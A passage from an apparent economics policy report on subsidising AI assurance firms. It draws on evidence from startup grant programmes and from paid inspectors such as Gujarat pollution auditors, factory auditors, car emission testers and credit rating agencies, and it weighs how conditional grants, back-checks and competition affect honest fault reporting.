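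*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about credit rating agencies, which judge how risky a bond is and are paid by the company that issues it. In its model, two agencies serve investors worse than one because the issuer can shop for the better rating. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) also finds that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings when they have rivals. There is some empirical evidence for this too. According to a Competition Policy International article, Becker and Milbourn found that ratings became less accurate as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share.

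The models' predictions differ because their assumptions differ. In Lizzeri's model, certifiers decide how much to disclose, but readers understand what a certificate means. In Bolton and colleagues' model, rating agencies can understate risk, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. AI assurance looks more like the second model, because clients often control whether a report becomes public and most readers see only a summary. Bolton and colleagues suggest that issuers should pay before they learn the rating and that every rating should be made public. The pymetrics audit came close to meeting these terms.

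Subsidy also depends on the judgement of officials. Juhász and colleagues consider the theoretical case for industrial policy strong, and trace most of the controversy to two practical objections. Governments may know too little to choose well, and the firms they support may gain influence over them (political capture). They reply to both objections that a government does not have to pick winners every time if it can stop supporting losers. The US government guaranteed loans to the solar company Solyndra, which failed, and to Tesla, which survived and became very large. A portfolio with no failures would probably be too cautious. But officials backed Solyndra long after it was clear that the company would not be viable. Avoiding this takes clear benchmarks, close monitoring and a set procedure for ending support.

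These safeguards are hard to apply to assurance because officials can see a vendor's revenue but not how rigorous its evaluations are. A government that owned shares in a careless vendor would also lose money by exposing that vendor.

Assurance firms can also be captured by the companies whose systems they test. Esposito and Zhang show that when test scores affect market access or reputation, AI developers have an incentive to influence the tests. A developer can do this without falsifying anything, by pressing for questions that its models answer well and for the early retirement of those they fail. Public laboratories such as NPL face a version of this risk, because they must ask the industry which testing problems matter most.

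Economists differ on how far the risks of capture and incompetence should deter governments. Maloney and Nayyar (2017), in *Industrial Policy, Information, and Government Capacity*, argue that these risks threaten both broad and targeted policies, but that economists have found more convincing market failures to justify the broad ones. This argument would favour funding test methods that every assessor can use over giving grants to selected firms. Juhász and Lane (2024), in *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy*, are more hopeful that policymakers can deal with political constraints once they understand them.

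Even a well-chosen grant may achieve little if it crowds out other spending. For example, a private investor who would have funded the same project may put the money elsewhere. A grant can also crowd out rivals' hiring. Esposito and Zhang report pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. Those who did the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those who did the easiest quarter. Since micro1 sells this kind of labour, its clients may not be typical, but the data are consistent with a shortage of people who can write difficult tests. If a subsidised firm hires ten such people away from its rivals, it will find more faults and the rivals will find fewer. Training new testers would avoid this problem, as would AI tools that do some of their work.

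### When a vendor reports a fault

A small model with hypothetical numbers makes it easier to see how a grant affects honest reporting.

A vendor has found a serious fault in a client's system. If it reports the fault, it loses the client with probability *p*, and with the client the future fees, worth *V*. If it hides the fault, someone discovers this with probability *q*, and the vendor loses *L* in damages and lost business. A vendor that cares only about money will report the fault when

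*qL > pV*

Suppose a vendor that reports a fault has an even chance (*p* = 0.5) of losing the client, whose future fees are worth £40,000. If the vendor hides the fault, it has a 2% chance (*q* = 0.02) of being caught, and the penalty is £500,000. Hiding the fault saves the vendor £20,000 on average and costs it £10,000 on average in penalties, so the vendor hides it.

Now the government gives the vendor £2.5 million with no conditions attached. The vendor keeps the money whether or not it reports the fault, so the comparison is still £20,000 against £10,000. But if the vendor has to repay the grant when it is caught hiding the fault, *L* rises to £3 million and the expected loss from hiding rises to £60,000.

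| | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from hiding | The vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | £20,000 | £10,000 | Hide |
| £2.5 million, unconditional | £20,000 | £10,000 | Hide |
| £2.5 million, repayable if caught | £20,000 | £60,000 | Report |

Any repayable sum above £500,000 would be enough to make the vendor report the fault, so most of that £2.5 million is unnecessary. A repayable £100,000, the size of the award that Coefficient and Bays Consulting shared, would not be enough, because it would raise the expected loss from hiding the fault only to £12,000. The government could instead raise *q*, the chance of getting caught. If repeat checks brought it above 4%, the vendor would report the fault without any grant.

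Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, reach a similar result for detection. In their model, AI companies must hire private regulators, who decide whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe behaviour. Investing reduces a regulator's profit. A flat government payment does not encourage investment, because regulators receive it whether or not they invest. A bounty for every unsafe company caught also fails, because companies behave safely when they face a capable regulator, who then catches nobody and earns no bounty. The regulator stops investing, and companies go back to behaving unsafely.

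In the model, a payment works if the government takes it back when the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. If careless regulators detect nothing, the payment only has to be larger than the cost of good methods, which is one unit. But the government needs its own way to discover what the regulators missed.

The funder must also decide which failures trigger repayment. If a vendor has to repay only when it knowingly hid a fault, it can protect itself by not looking very hard. That rule would improve honest reporting but reduce detection. If any missed fault triggers repayment, careful vendors are at risk too. If each missed fault has a 2% chance of being discovered, a vendor that honestly misses ten has about an 18% chance of losing its grant. It might turn the money down, or avoid the complicated systems that most need an audit. A funder could ask for repayment only when a vendor missed faults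 that a competent assessor would have found, but then someone would have to define competence.

### Where the model is too simple

The model begins after the vendor has found a fault, so it leaves out the most obvious benefit of a grant, that the vendor may find more faults. Most people would call that a success, even if the grant didn't make the vendor any more honest.

An unconditional grant can also make a vendor more honest if it lets the firm plan further ahead. Suppose a startup has a reputation worth £1.5 million, which it would lose if a fault it hid were exposed. If the startup has a 50% chance of surviving long enough for that to happen, and a 2% chance of exposure if it does survive, the expected loss from hiding the fault is £15,000. That is less than the £20,000 in client fees it would risk by reporting the fault. If a grant raises the chance of survival to 90%, the expected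 loss rises to £27,000 and the startup reports the fault. This assumes that the client pays soon, while the fault would take years to come out.

Research on financial auditors supports the idea that firms with more to lose are more careful. Lennox, in *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?*, describes two theories of why large auditors should be more accurate: they lose more future income when their reports prove wrong, and they face larger penalties in court. Lennox found that their reports were more accurate, after controlling for differences between clients. A grant does not turn a startup into a large auditor, but it may help the startup grow until it has a reputation to protect.

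Dependence on a single client has a similar effect. If losing one contract would force a startup to close, the contract is worth far more to it than £40,000. If *V* were £200,000, the expected loss from reporting a fault would be £100,000, and even the repayable grant in the table would not persuade the vendor to report it. Cash in the bank removes the threat of closure and brings *V* back to £40,000. The vendor would still hide the fault if the grant were unconditional, but the repayment clause would now be enough to make it report. However, a grant cannot remove the vendor's dependence on a developer for permission to test its next model.

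Repayment clauses also have a weakness, because a startup may be unable to pay. Suppose the firm has only the original £500,000 to lose and has already spent the grant on salaries. The repayment clause then adds nothing to its possible loss, and the expected loss from hiding the fault returns to £10,000. A funder can avoid this by withholding some of the money. If £600,000 remained unpaid until independent checks were complete, the expected loss would be £22,000, just enough to make the vendor report the fault. Public funders already pay in stages, as the EIC does with Deeploy, although the condition for payment there has no evident link to the accuracy of the company's software.

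Subsidies may also bring in new rivals, making it easier for a dissatisfied client to leave. If *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, reporting the fault would cost the vendor £32,000 on average. Competition may also push fees down, which makes each client less valuable but leaves the vendor with less future profit to protect. Overall, subsidies could make vendors more or less willing to report faults.

Finally, some clients want to hear about faults. A hospital that would bear the consequences of a faulty diagnostic tool has little reason to punish an auditor for finding the problem. In the example, the vendor reports the fault even without a grant if the chance of losing the client is below 25%. Many assessors would report it at higher odds too, because they take pride in their work or think hiding it would be wrong.

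### Predictions that evidence can check

If a lack of capital holds assurance firms back, grants should help them to survive, raise private money and build products. Unconditional grants should do less to make firms more willing to report unwelcome findings, except at firms that were close to failure or relied heavily on one client. The theory would be hard to defend if subsidised firms became much more honest even though the same clients still chose and paid them and nobody checked their work more often.

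Theory predicts that what assessors report will depend on who pays them and how often someone repeats the assessment, even if their skills and tools stay the same. Having more assessors should make reports more lenient where clients mainly want a certificate, but should do little harm, and may help, where clients themselves suffer from the faults that an assessor misses.

If buyers cannot judge quality, a vendor's prices and sales should have little to do with how many faults its product finds. A strong link between them would undermine much of the case against subsidy, because officials could use commercial success as a rough guide to rigor.

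Comparing the amount of subsidy with later performance will not settle these questions. Juhász and colleagues show that if a government gives the most money to the industries with the worst market failures, subsidies will correlate with poor performance, because even the best subsidy only partly offsets the failure. The same correlation appears if a government subsidises its political friends. Comparing similar firms with and without grants is better, but it understates the grant's benefit if unsubsidised rivals copy a new test method, and overstates it if the subsidised firm has hired its rivals' best testers.

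## What causal studies of startup grants show

Studies of grants in other industries mostly support the prediction that public money helps young firms that are short of capital. In one US programme, a modest grant roughly doubled a small firm's chance of raising venture capital. But the researchers measured firms' growth and patenting, not how well the firms' products worked. Their results can help a government predict whether subsidy will enlarge the assurance industry, but are little help in predicting whether it will make the industry more rigorous.

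### Winners and near misses

Firms that win grants may do better than other firms only because officials picked good ones. To isolate the effect of the money, economists study competitions in which officials rank the applicants and fund them from the top until the budget runs out. Suppose two of eleven applicants win. The second- and third-ranked firms were probably about equally promising, but only the second got a grant. It might do better afterwards by luck, but over hundreds of competitions luck should even out, so a consistent gap between the lowest-ranked winners and the highest-ranked losers is the effect of the grant.

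Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, they fit an equation to the applicants' records:

*later outcome = β × grant + f(rank) + γ × earlier outcome + competition effect + chance*

*Grant* is 1 for winners and 0 for everyone else. The function *f* allows for the possibility that better-ranked firms would have done better anyway, and the competition effect removes differences between years and technologies. *β*, the effect of the grant, is the jump that remains at the cut-off.

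Comparing firms just above and just below the funding cutoff is unreliable if officials can push a favoured applicant over it, so researchers check that the two groups looked alike before the award. Even then, the result applies only to firms near the cutoff. An outstanding applicant might gain less from a grant because private investors would have funded it anyway.

### Energy startups in the US

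*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) was the first large study of this kind on research grants to companies. The grants came from the Department of Energy's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which US federal agencies fund research at small firms. A firm could win a Phase 1 award of up to $150,000 to spend about nine months showing that its idea was feasible, then apply for a Phase 2 award of up to $1 million. The officials who ranked the applicants did not know how many would win, because a separate office decided that. The rankings cover more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013.

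*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier version of the study, found that a Phase 1 award increased a firm's chance of later raising venture capital from 10% to 19%, with most of the increase coming within two years. The award also increased the firm's chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019) matched applicants to census records and found that a grant increased firms' employment by about 19% and their revenue by about 15%.

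The effect on patents is positive, but its size depends on the statistical model. Howell weighted each firm's patents by how often later patents cited them, as a rough guide to their importance. Winners had about two and a half times as many weighted patents in one model and about 30% more in another. The evidence on survival is weaker still. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her research, lists survival among the gains, but she found no robust effect on survival in her 2014 paper and no effect on failure in her 2019 analysis.

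Young firms gained the most. Firms no more than two years old filed about twelve times as many successful patent applications within three years as they would have without the grant, though this estimate is imprecise. Howell found no reliable effect for older firms. The grants also helped solar and wind firms more than coal and gas firms, and had larger effects when venture capital was scarce. We would expect this pattern if the grants worked by relieving a shortage of money.

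The larger Phase 2 awards achieved much less. They had no significant effect on jobs, revenue or wages, and their effect on patents lost significance once Howell included firms that had won before. Too few firms competed for each award to allow a cut-off comparison, so she compared all winners with all losers, which should have overstated the grants' effect if officials chose well. Phase 2 may have achieved less partly because many of the best firms never applied. About 37% of Phase 1 winners did not apply, rising to 55% among those that had raised venture capital within two years. Some had sold too much of the company to investors to remain eligible, and others found the paperwork too onerous.

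Howell's evidence suggests that small grants attract investors by paying for work that proves the technology, rather than by acting as a seal of approval. The department's rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so investors had little reason to treat an award as a sign of quality. Oscilla Power, a startup that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase 1 award in May 2011 and used it to test a prototype. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors, which its chief executive credited to the test results rather than the prestige of the award.

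An assurance startup could use a grant in the same way, but its prototype would be harder to judge. An investor can see whether a wave generator produces electricity, but would have to try a bias-testing tool on systems with known biases to learn whether it finds them. Without such a trial, the easiest thing for the startup to prove is that customers will buy the tool.

### Larger grants in Europe

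The EU ran a similar programme, the SME Instrument, before the EIC Accelerator, which backed Giskard and Deeploy. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) covers 14,904 applications and 719 grants from 2014 to 2017, in almost every industry and more than 40 countries. Four experts scored each proposal without seeing one another's marks or knowing how many grants there would be. The typical applicant was a five-year-old firm with eight employees.

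| Outcome | US energy grants of up to $150,000 (Howell) | EU grants averaging €1.6 million (Santoleri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investment | Chance of venture capital up from 10% to 19% | Chance of private equity up by 7 to 12 percentage points, against an average of 4% |
| Patents, weighted by citations | About 30% more, or 2.5 times as many | 15% to 31% more |
| Employees | 19% more | 24% to 33% more |
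| Revenue | 15% more | 28% to 48% more, but imprecise |
| Failure | No consistent effect | 4 to 7 percentage points lower, against an average of 6% |

As in the US, younger and smaller firms gained more, as did firms in poorer countries and in places where credit was harder to get. The grants also raised the rate at which new firms appeared in a winning firm's region and industry by about 4% to 6%.

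The SME Instrument also allowed a direct test of whether official approval helps a firm when no money comes with it. Proposals that met the quality standard but missed out because the budget had run out received a certificate, the "Seal of Excellence", to show to other investors. Firms with the certificate did no better than firms with neither the certificate nor a grant. This slightly eases the worry that a careless assurance firm could use a government award to attract business. But the study measured firms' performance after they received the seal, and companies choosing an auditor may pay more attention to a government's name than investors do.

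The two programmes produced opposite results on grant size. In the US, awards of $150,000 worked well and those of $1 million did little. In the EU, large grants worked, while Santoleri and colleagues found that separate grants of €50,000 for early feasibility work had no effect. This may be because different kinds of firms applied. European firms could apply directly for the large grant, whereas the US programme offered it only to firms that had already won a small one, many of which no longer needed it. If Coefficient and Bays Consulting split their £100,000 evenly, each received only slightly more than the €50,000 that had no effect in the EU.

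Grants do not always work. Among the other cut-off studies that Santoleri and colleagues review, a study of a Chinese programme found no effect on survival, patents or venture funding. Another, of a regional scheme in Italy, found no average effect on investment. A third, in Michigan, found that funded firms survived longer and raised more money but did not patent more.

Iori, Mina and Santoleri (2023), in *R&D grants and the novelty of innovation*, also found that winners of the European grants moved into technical fields that were new to them. This matters for assurance because testers have to keep up with new kinds of AI system, although a firm can enter a new field and do mediocre work there.

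### Firms that keep winning

Before Howell's study, researchers had to use rougher comparisons. *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner 1999) matched SBIR winners with similar firms and followed both for a decade. The winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital, but only in regions that already had plenty of it. Winning several awards brought no further improvement.

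Lerner and Kegler acknowledge in *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program* that matching cannot rule out that officials chose firms that were going to grow anyway. They also discuss Wallsten's finding that each dollar of SBIR money displaced about a dollar of the firm's own research spending. They reply that a small company built around one key scientist may be unable to work any faster, so it may sensibly use a grant to make its savings last longer.

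*Reauthorizing the Small Business Innovation Research Program Isn't Enough* (Schonander, 2026) uses the common name "mills" for companies that take SBIR money for years but earn little from anything else. Drawing on case studies of another federal programme, Lerner and Kegler explain that a firm can blame disappointing results on the riskiness of research, while using each grant to pay for equipment and staff and learning how to write the next application. The US energy data fit this account, because each previous award from the department reduced the effect of a new one on patents by about 20%.

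CSIS's *Are SBIR "Mills" Truly a Problem?* defends the heaviest winners of SBIR awards. It finds that 59% of them had held a sizeable defence contract before their first recorded SBIR award, and argues that most are established contractors that sell to the military instead of seeking private investors. An assurance firm might have equally good reasons to rely on public money, for instance if it developed tests for a regulator.

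Congress has considered rules to exclude firms that win grants often but fail to bring products to market. For jet engines or batteries, sales are a reasonable sign that a product works. In assurance, a similar rule could remove idle firms, but it could also favor careless assessors with many clients over careful ones with few.

### How the design of a competition matters

The US Air Force traditionally asked for a particular technology in each of its SBIR competitions. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* gives the example of a call to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018, the Air Force also began to hold open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it would need.

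*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared winners with near misses in open and narrowly specified competitions. Winning an open award made firms more likely to raise venture capital, to patent and to have the military adopt their technology. Winning a narrowly specified award had no positive effect on new technology, but made firms more likely to stay within the grant programme.

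The open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of defence work, which explains part of their success. Openness itself also seems to have helped. Among firms that entered both kinds of competition, open awards still had larger effects, and conventional awards worked better when their topics were less specific. Howell's explanation is that outsiders sometimes know of technical opportunities that officials have not noticed, and that a firm free to choose its own project can pick one that also has private customers.

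In assurance, the freedom to follow private customers could lead a firm towards producing quick paperwork. A funder could reduce this risk by letting firms choose their methods but setting the test itself. Firms could propose any way of finding a certain kind of fault, and part of their payment would depend on how many planted faults they found. The Air Force study did not examine such an arrangement. Sovereign AI's procurement challenge on AI agents already uses part of this design, since it specifies a problem and lets bidders choose how to solve it.

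Military adoption is the closest thing to a measure of quality in these studies. *Opening up Military Innovation*, an earlier version of the paper, counted defence contracts outside the grant programme as adoption. The Air Force bears the consequences if a product it buys fails, so a contract is some evidence that the product works.

Governments can also subsidise investors and let them choose the firms. Many US states give tax credits to "angels", individuals who invest their own money in young companies. Howell and other colleagues found that these credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but did not appear to create high-tech firms or jobs. Much of the extra money went to slow-growing companies, and some investors claimed the credit for deals they would have made anyway. Direct grants leave more of the choice to officials, but in the programmes that worked, the grants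 reached firms that needed the money.

### Support for cybersecurity startups

Cybersecurity is the industry most like AI assurance among those where the UK has supported startups for years. Its customers have similar trouble judging what they buy, because a company that has suffered no breach cannot easily tell whether its security software worked or nobody attacked. The government has paid for several accelerators, which give young firms training, advice and contacts.

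CyberASAP helps academics turn security research into businesses. IT Security Guru's *UK Government-Backed Cyber Security Programme Alumni Raise £47.4m in Follow-On Investment* (2026) reports that it has helped create 42 companies in nine years. The £47.4m averages about £1.1 million per company, but there is no comparison group. Some of these academics would have founded companies without help, and the programme presumably chose people with promising ideas. DSIT's *Evaluation of CyberASAP* (2025) goes further, with separate assessments of the programme's impact and value for money.

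Cyber Runway, which began in 2021, supports firms at several stages of growth. In *Cyber Runway*, Plexal, which runs the programme, reports on 67 firms in the stream for businesses ready to expand. During the programme, their revenue rose by 20%, investment by 8% and headcount by 22%. These firms joined because they were about to grow, so the figures do not show how much of the growth the programme caused.

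DSIT commissioned a more thorough study, the *Evaluation of the Cyber Runway programme*, from the consultancy KPMG to assess how well the programme ran, how participants benefited and what it did for the wider economy and society. The study includes surveys of unsuccessful applicants as well as participants. Rejected firms can serve as a comparison group, but a fair comparison would have to allow for the programme having picked the stronger applicants, and for firms that had gone out of business being less likely to answer a survey.

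LORCA, an earlier accelerator in London, offered office space, technical and business expertise, and introductions to investors. DSIT's *Evaluation of the LORCA programme* (2023) covers LORCA's work from 2018 to 2022. Through NCSC For Startups, the National Cyber Security Centre gave young firms access to its technical experts, who should be better placed than a business coach to judge whether a product works.

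Measuring the effect on security would take a different kind of study. Researchers could attack the products in a laboratory, or compare breaches at companies that bought them with breaches at similar companies that did not. Innovate UK and Plexal have announced growth in revenue, investment and jobs, but a startup could have contributed to that growth even if its software missed most attacks. The stated aims of the Cyber Runway evaluation do not include testing products.

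### Growth is not rigor

Nearly all the evidence on grants measures commercial outcomes or patents, which are poor guides to whether an assurance firm evaluates rigorously. A firm that sells fast compliance could do well on revenue, investment and survival. It might do badly only on patents, but a patent shows that an invention is new, not that it finds faults, and a careful assessor who uses published test methods may never file one.

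Venture capital funding is an especially awkward measure of a subsidy's success. In a review of four decades of SBIR evaluations, Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) describe the programme as a way for the government to invest in risky technologies with large benefits for others. Investors care mainly about the benefits a company can keep for itself, so a firm whose testing method every assessor can copy may be a poor investment for them even if subsidising it is an excellent use of public money.

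Funders could use the cut-off method to measure rigor. A year or two after a competition, they could give the lowest-ranked winners and the highest-ranked losers the same AI systems with planted faults, and compare how many faults each firm found. To test whether firms also report faults honestly, funders would have to disguise the exercise as work for an ordinary client, so that the firms expected to lose business by reporting a fault.

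The main obstacle to a causal study of AI assurance grants is the small number of firms. Suppose unsubsidised firms find, on average, half of the faults planted to test them, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between firms, and a grant raises the average to 60%. A randomised experiment would need about 63 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a comparison of firms just above and below a funding cut-off would need more. Only two private firms are known to have received UK grants for AI assurance.

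## What field studies of paid inspectors show

Nobody appears to have run a field experiment on AI auditors, but companies have long paid private inspectors to check factories, test cars and rate bonds. The best evidence comes from India, where environmental auditors became far more truthful after a reform in which the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them and someone else repeated part of their work. Studies of car inspection and credit ratings suggest that adding inspectors without changing who pays them can make their reports less reliable.

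### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Each audit team needs four qualified members and can audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors whose reports prove inaccurate.

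Regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit reports unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (around $800). Plants paid 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement on all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. During 2009 and 2010, 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers picked an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough for a proper audit and a small profit. Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced,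 usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% of the auditors' readings at these plants were between 75% and 100% of that limit. Only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit. If the plants had simply been doing the minimum needed to comply, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster just below the limit.

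The results for all pollutants allow a rough estimate of rigor, defined here as the share of readings truly above the limit that auditors reported as above it. The estimate assumes that auditors never reported a false violation.

| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
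| Implied rigor | 0.35 | 0.86 |

False reports of compliance fell from 28.8% of readings to 5.4%. At reformed plants, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of readings in the back-checks, which shows that some auditors were still shading their results. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from more honest reporting, because an auditor who had invented a reading may never have known the true one.

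The reforms changed how the same audit firms reported, rather than only attracting better auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an unreformed one. If these firms had mainly lacked skill or equipment, they should have done equally badly at both. This supports the prediction from economic theory that reports depend on who pays the assessor and who checks the work.

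About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower when the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. This matches how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Truthful audits of AI systems would likewise change developers' behaviour mainly where someone acts on the findings.

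### Which of the reforms mattered

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each part. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some would make little sense alone. Back-checks, for instance, are less effective if a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor more clients.

There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of two parts of the package, accuracy pay and back-checks. Auditors at reformed plants reported higher pollution from the start, so the package had some effect before accuracy pay began. When it began, their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to those at the other plants. The timing suggests that accuracy pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise it, and something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have had an effect. Among plants that had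 chosen their own auditors, an audit firm reported more accurately if the colleges had recently back-checked one of its clients. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment.

Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. On average, an auditor received 21,000 rupees more for a reformed audit, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements. An auditor whom nobody checked could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues reach this conclusion by economic reasoning and did not test it. Still, higher pay without checks is the closest parallel in the experiment to an unconditional grant for an assurance firm.

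The Gujarat results therefore support changing who chooses, pays and checks the assessor, but offer little support for raising assessors' pay alone. The reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on cleaner equipment, and the researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a much larger study of factory inspections, also suggests that it matters who pays. Many clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, underpay workers or block fire exits. The paper describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 to a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

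One study covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. The study compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the result. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, so factories with violations to hide could not easily arrange to pay for a more lenient audit. But nobody repeated the inspections, so the number of violations that auditors missed is unknown.

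In AI hiring, an employer that buys screening software resembles the brand, and the software's vendor resembles the factory. By this analogy, an employer that commissions its own audit should learn of more faults than one that relies on an audit the vendor paid for. The analogy is weaker when the employer needs the audit only to satisfy the law.

### What happens when more inspectors compete

Subsidies for assurance startups give clients more assessors to choose from. Car inspection in New York State gives some idea of what might follow. The state licenses private garages and other businesses to test emissions at a fixed price, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. These businesses earn little from the test, but a loyal customer can bring in thousands of dollars of repair work. Owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same business the following year.

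Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional facility within 0.2 miles. That increase is small, but because 93% of cars pass anyway, it means each extra rival was associated with passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

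Several details suggest that leniency was the cause. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were more facilities nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, which the rules allowed to be tested with more of their self-checks incomplete. This made it easier to hide a fault by wiping the car's computer. However, Bennett and colleagues do not treat the result as definitive proof of causation, because facilities do not open at random.

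Each nearby rival raised pass rates about four times as much at new facilities as at established ones. However, new facilities without rivals were almost one percentage point stricter than established ones. On these estimates, new facilities became more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals nearby, and only about 6% of facilities had that many. About three-quarters of new facilities closed within two years, so fear of failure may explain much of their behaviour. A grant that helps a startup survive could reduce this pressure, even as it adds to the number of competitors.

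About two million tests ended in failure over the four years. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more would have done so if no facility had had a rival within 0.2 miles. Earlier studies that they cite, mostly of an older kind of test, found that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Local competition may therefore account for only a small part of this fraud, and an inspector with no close rival still has reason to please the customer.

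In credit ratings, competition seems to have done more damage. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare industries.

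The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch's share was larger, and those ratings were less closely related to bond yields and predicted default less well. In one of the researchers' models, when Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safer investments, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Firms' accounts predicted default as well as before, so defaults had not simply become harder to foresee.

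One explanation is that a new rival leaves an agency with less future profit to protect. If so, a subsidised assurance firm could make other firms less careful even if its own work was excellent. The danger is greatest when mistakes take years to discover, as they can with bonds and AI systems.

The evidence on ratings is mixed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings? (2015)* re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share, considering the opposing view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studied government bonds from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

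New entrants could have less effect in AI assurance than in car inspection. A driver can easily try another garage, but a company that changes assessors has to explain its systems again and negotiate access to them. Assurance firms can also set their own prices, so a new one can attract clients with a discount instead of a lenient report. Discounts could still lead to less rigorous work, since some of Gujarat's auditors seem to have kept prices low by not measuring anything.

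In New York, competition had little effect where the test was hard to manipulate. A review of a client's policies leaves more to the assessor's judgement than a fixed test on a fixed set of data, so subsidising new entrants is probably riskier in governance reviews and certification than in technical testing.

### Training and reputation

Better training seems to make inspectors more rigorous, and governments can easily pay for it. In the factory study, audit teams reported more violations when a member had taken more of the company's courses, which covered skills such as spotting doctored payroll records. More experienced teams also reported more violations, but teams reported fewer when a member had inspected the same factory before, perhaps because returning auditors look for familiar problems or grow friendly with managers.

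These results count reported violations, and a well-trained auditor might add trivial ones. But in another study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more at factories with highly trained auditors, especially where the monitoring programme also signalled a cooperative approach. This is the strongest support in these field studies for an ordinary supply-side subsidy. A grant that teaches AI testers to recognise more kinds of fault could help them detect more faults even if their clients still pay them.

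Reputation can help too, even in a market as bad as Gujarat's. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used back-checks to compare 17 audit firms that plants had chosen. Fifteen reported less pollution than the back-checks found, although the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The firms ranged from about right to under-reporting by 1.5 standard deviations.

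The accurate firms stayed in business. A firm more accurate than three-quarters of its rivals earned about 12% more per audit than one more accurate than only a quarter of them, though with so few firms this could be chance. Plants that hired the more accurate firm also faced 22% fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

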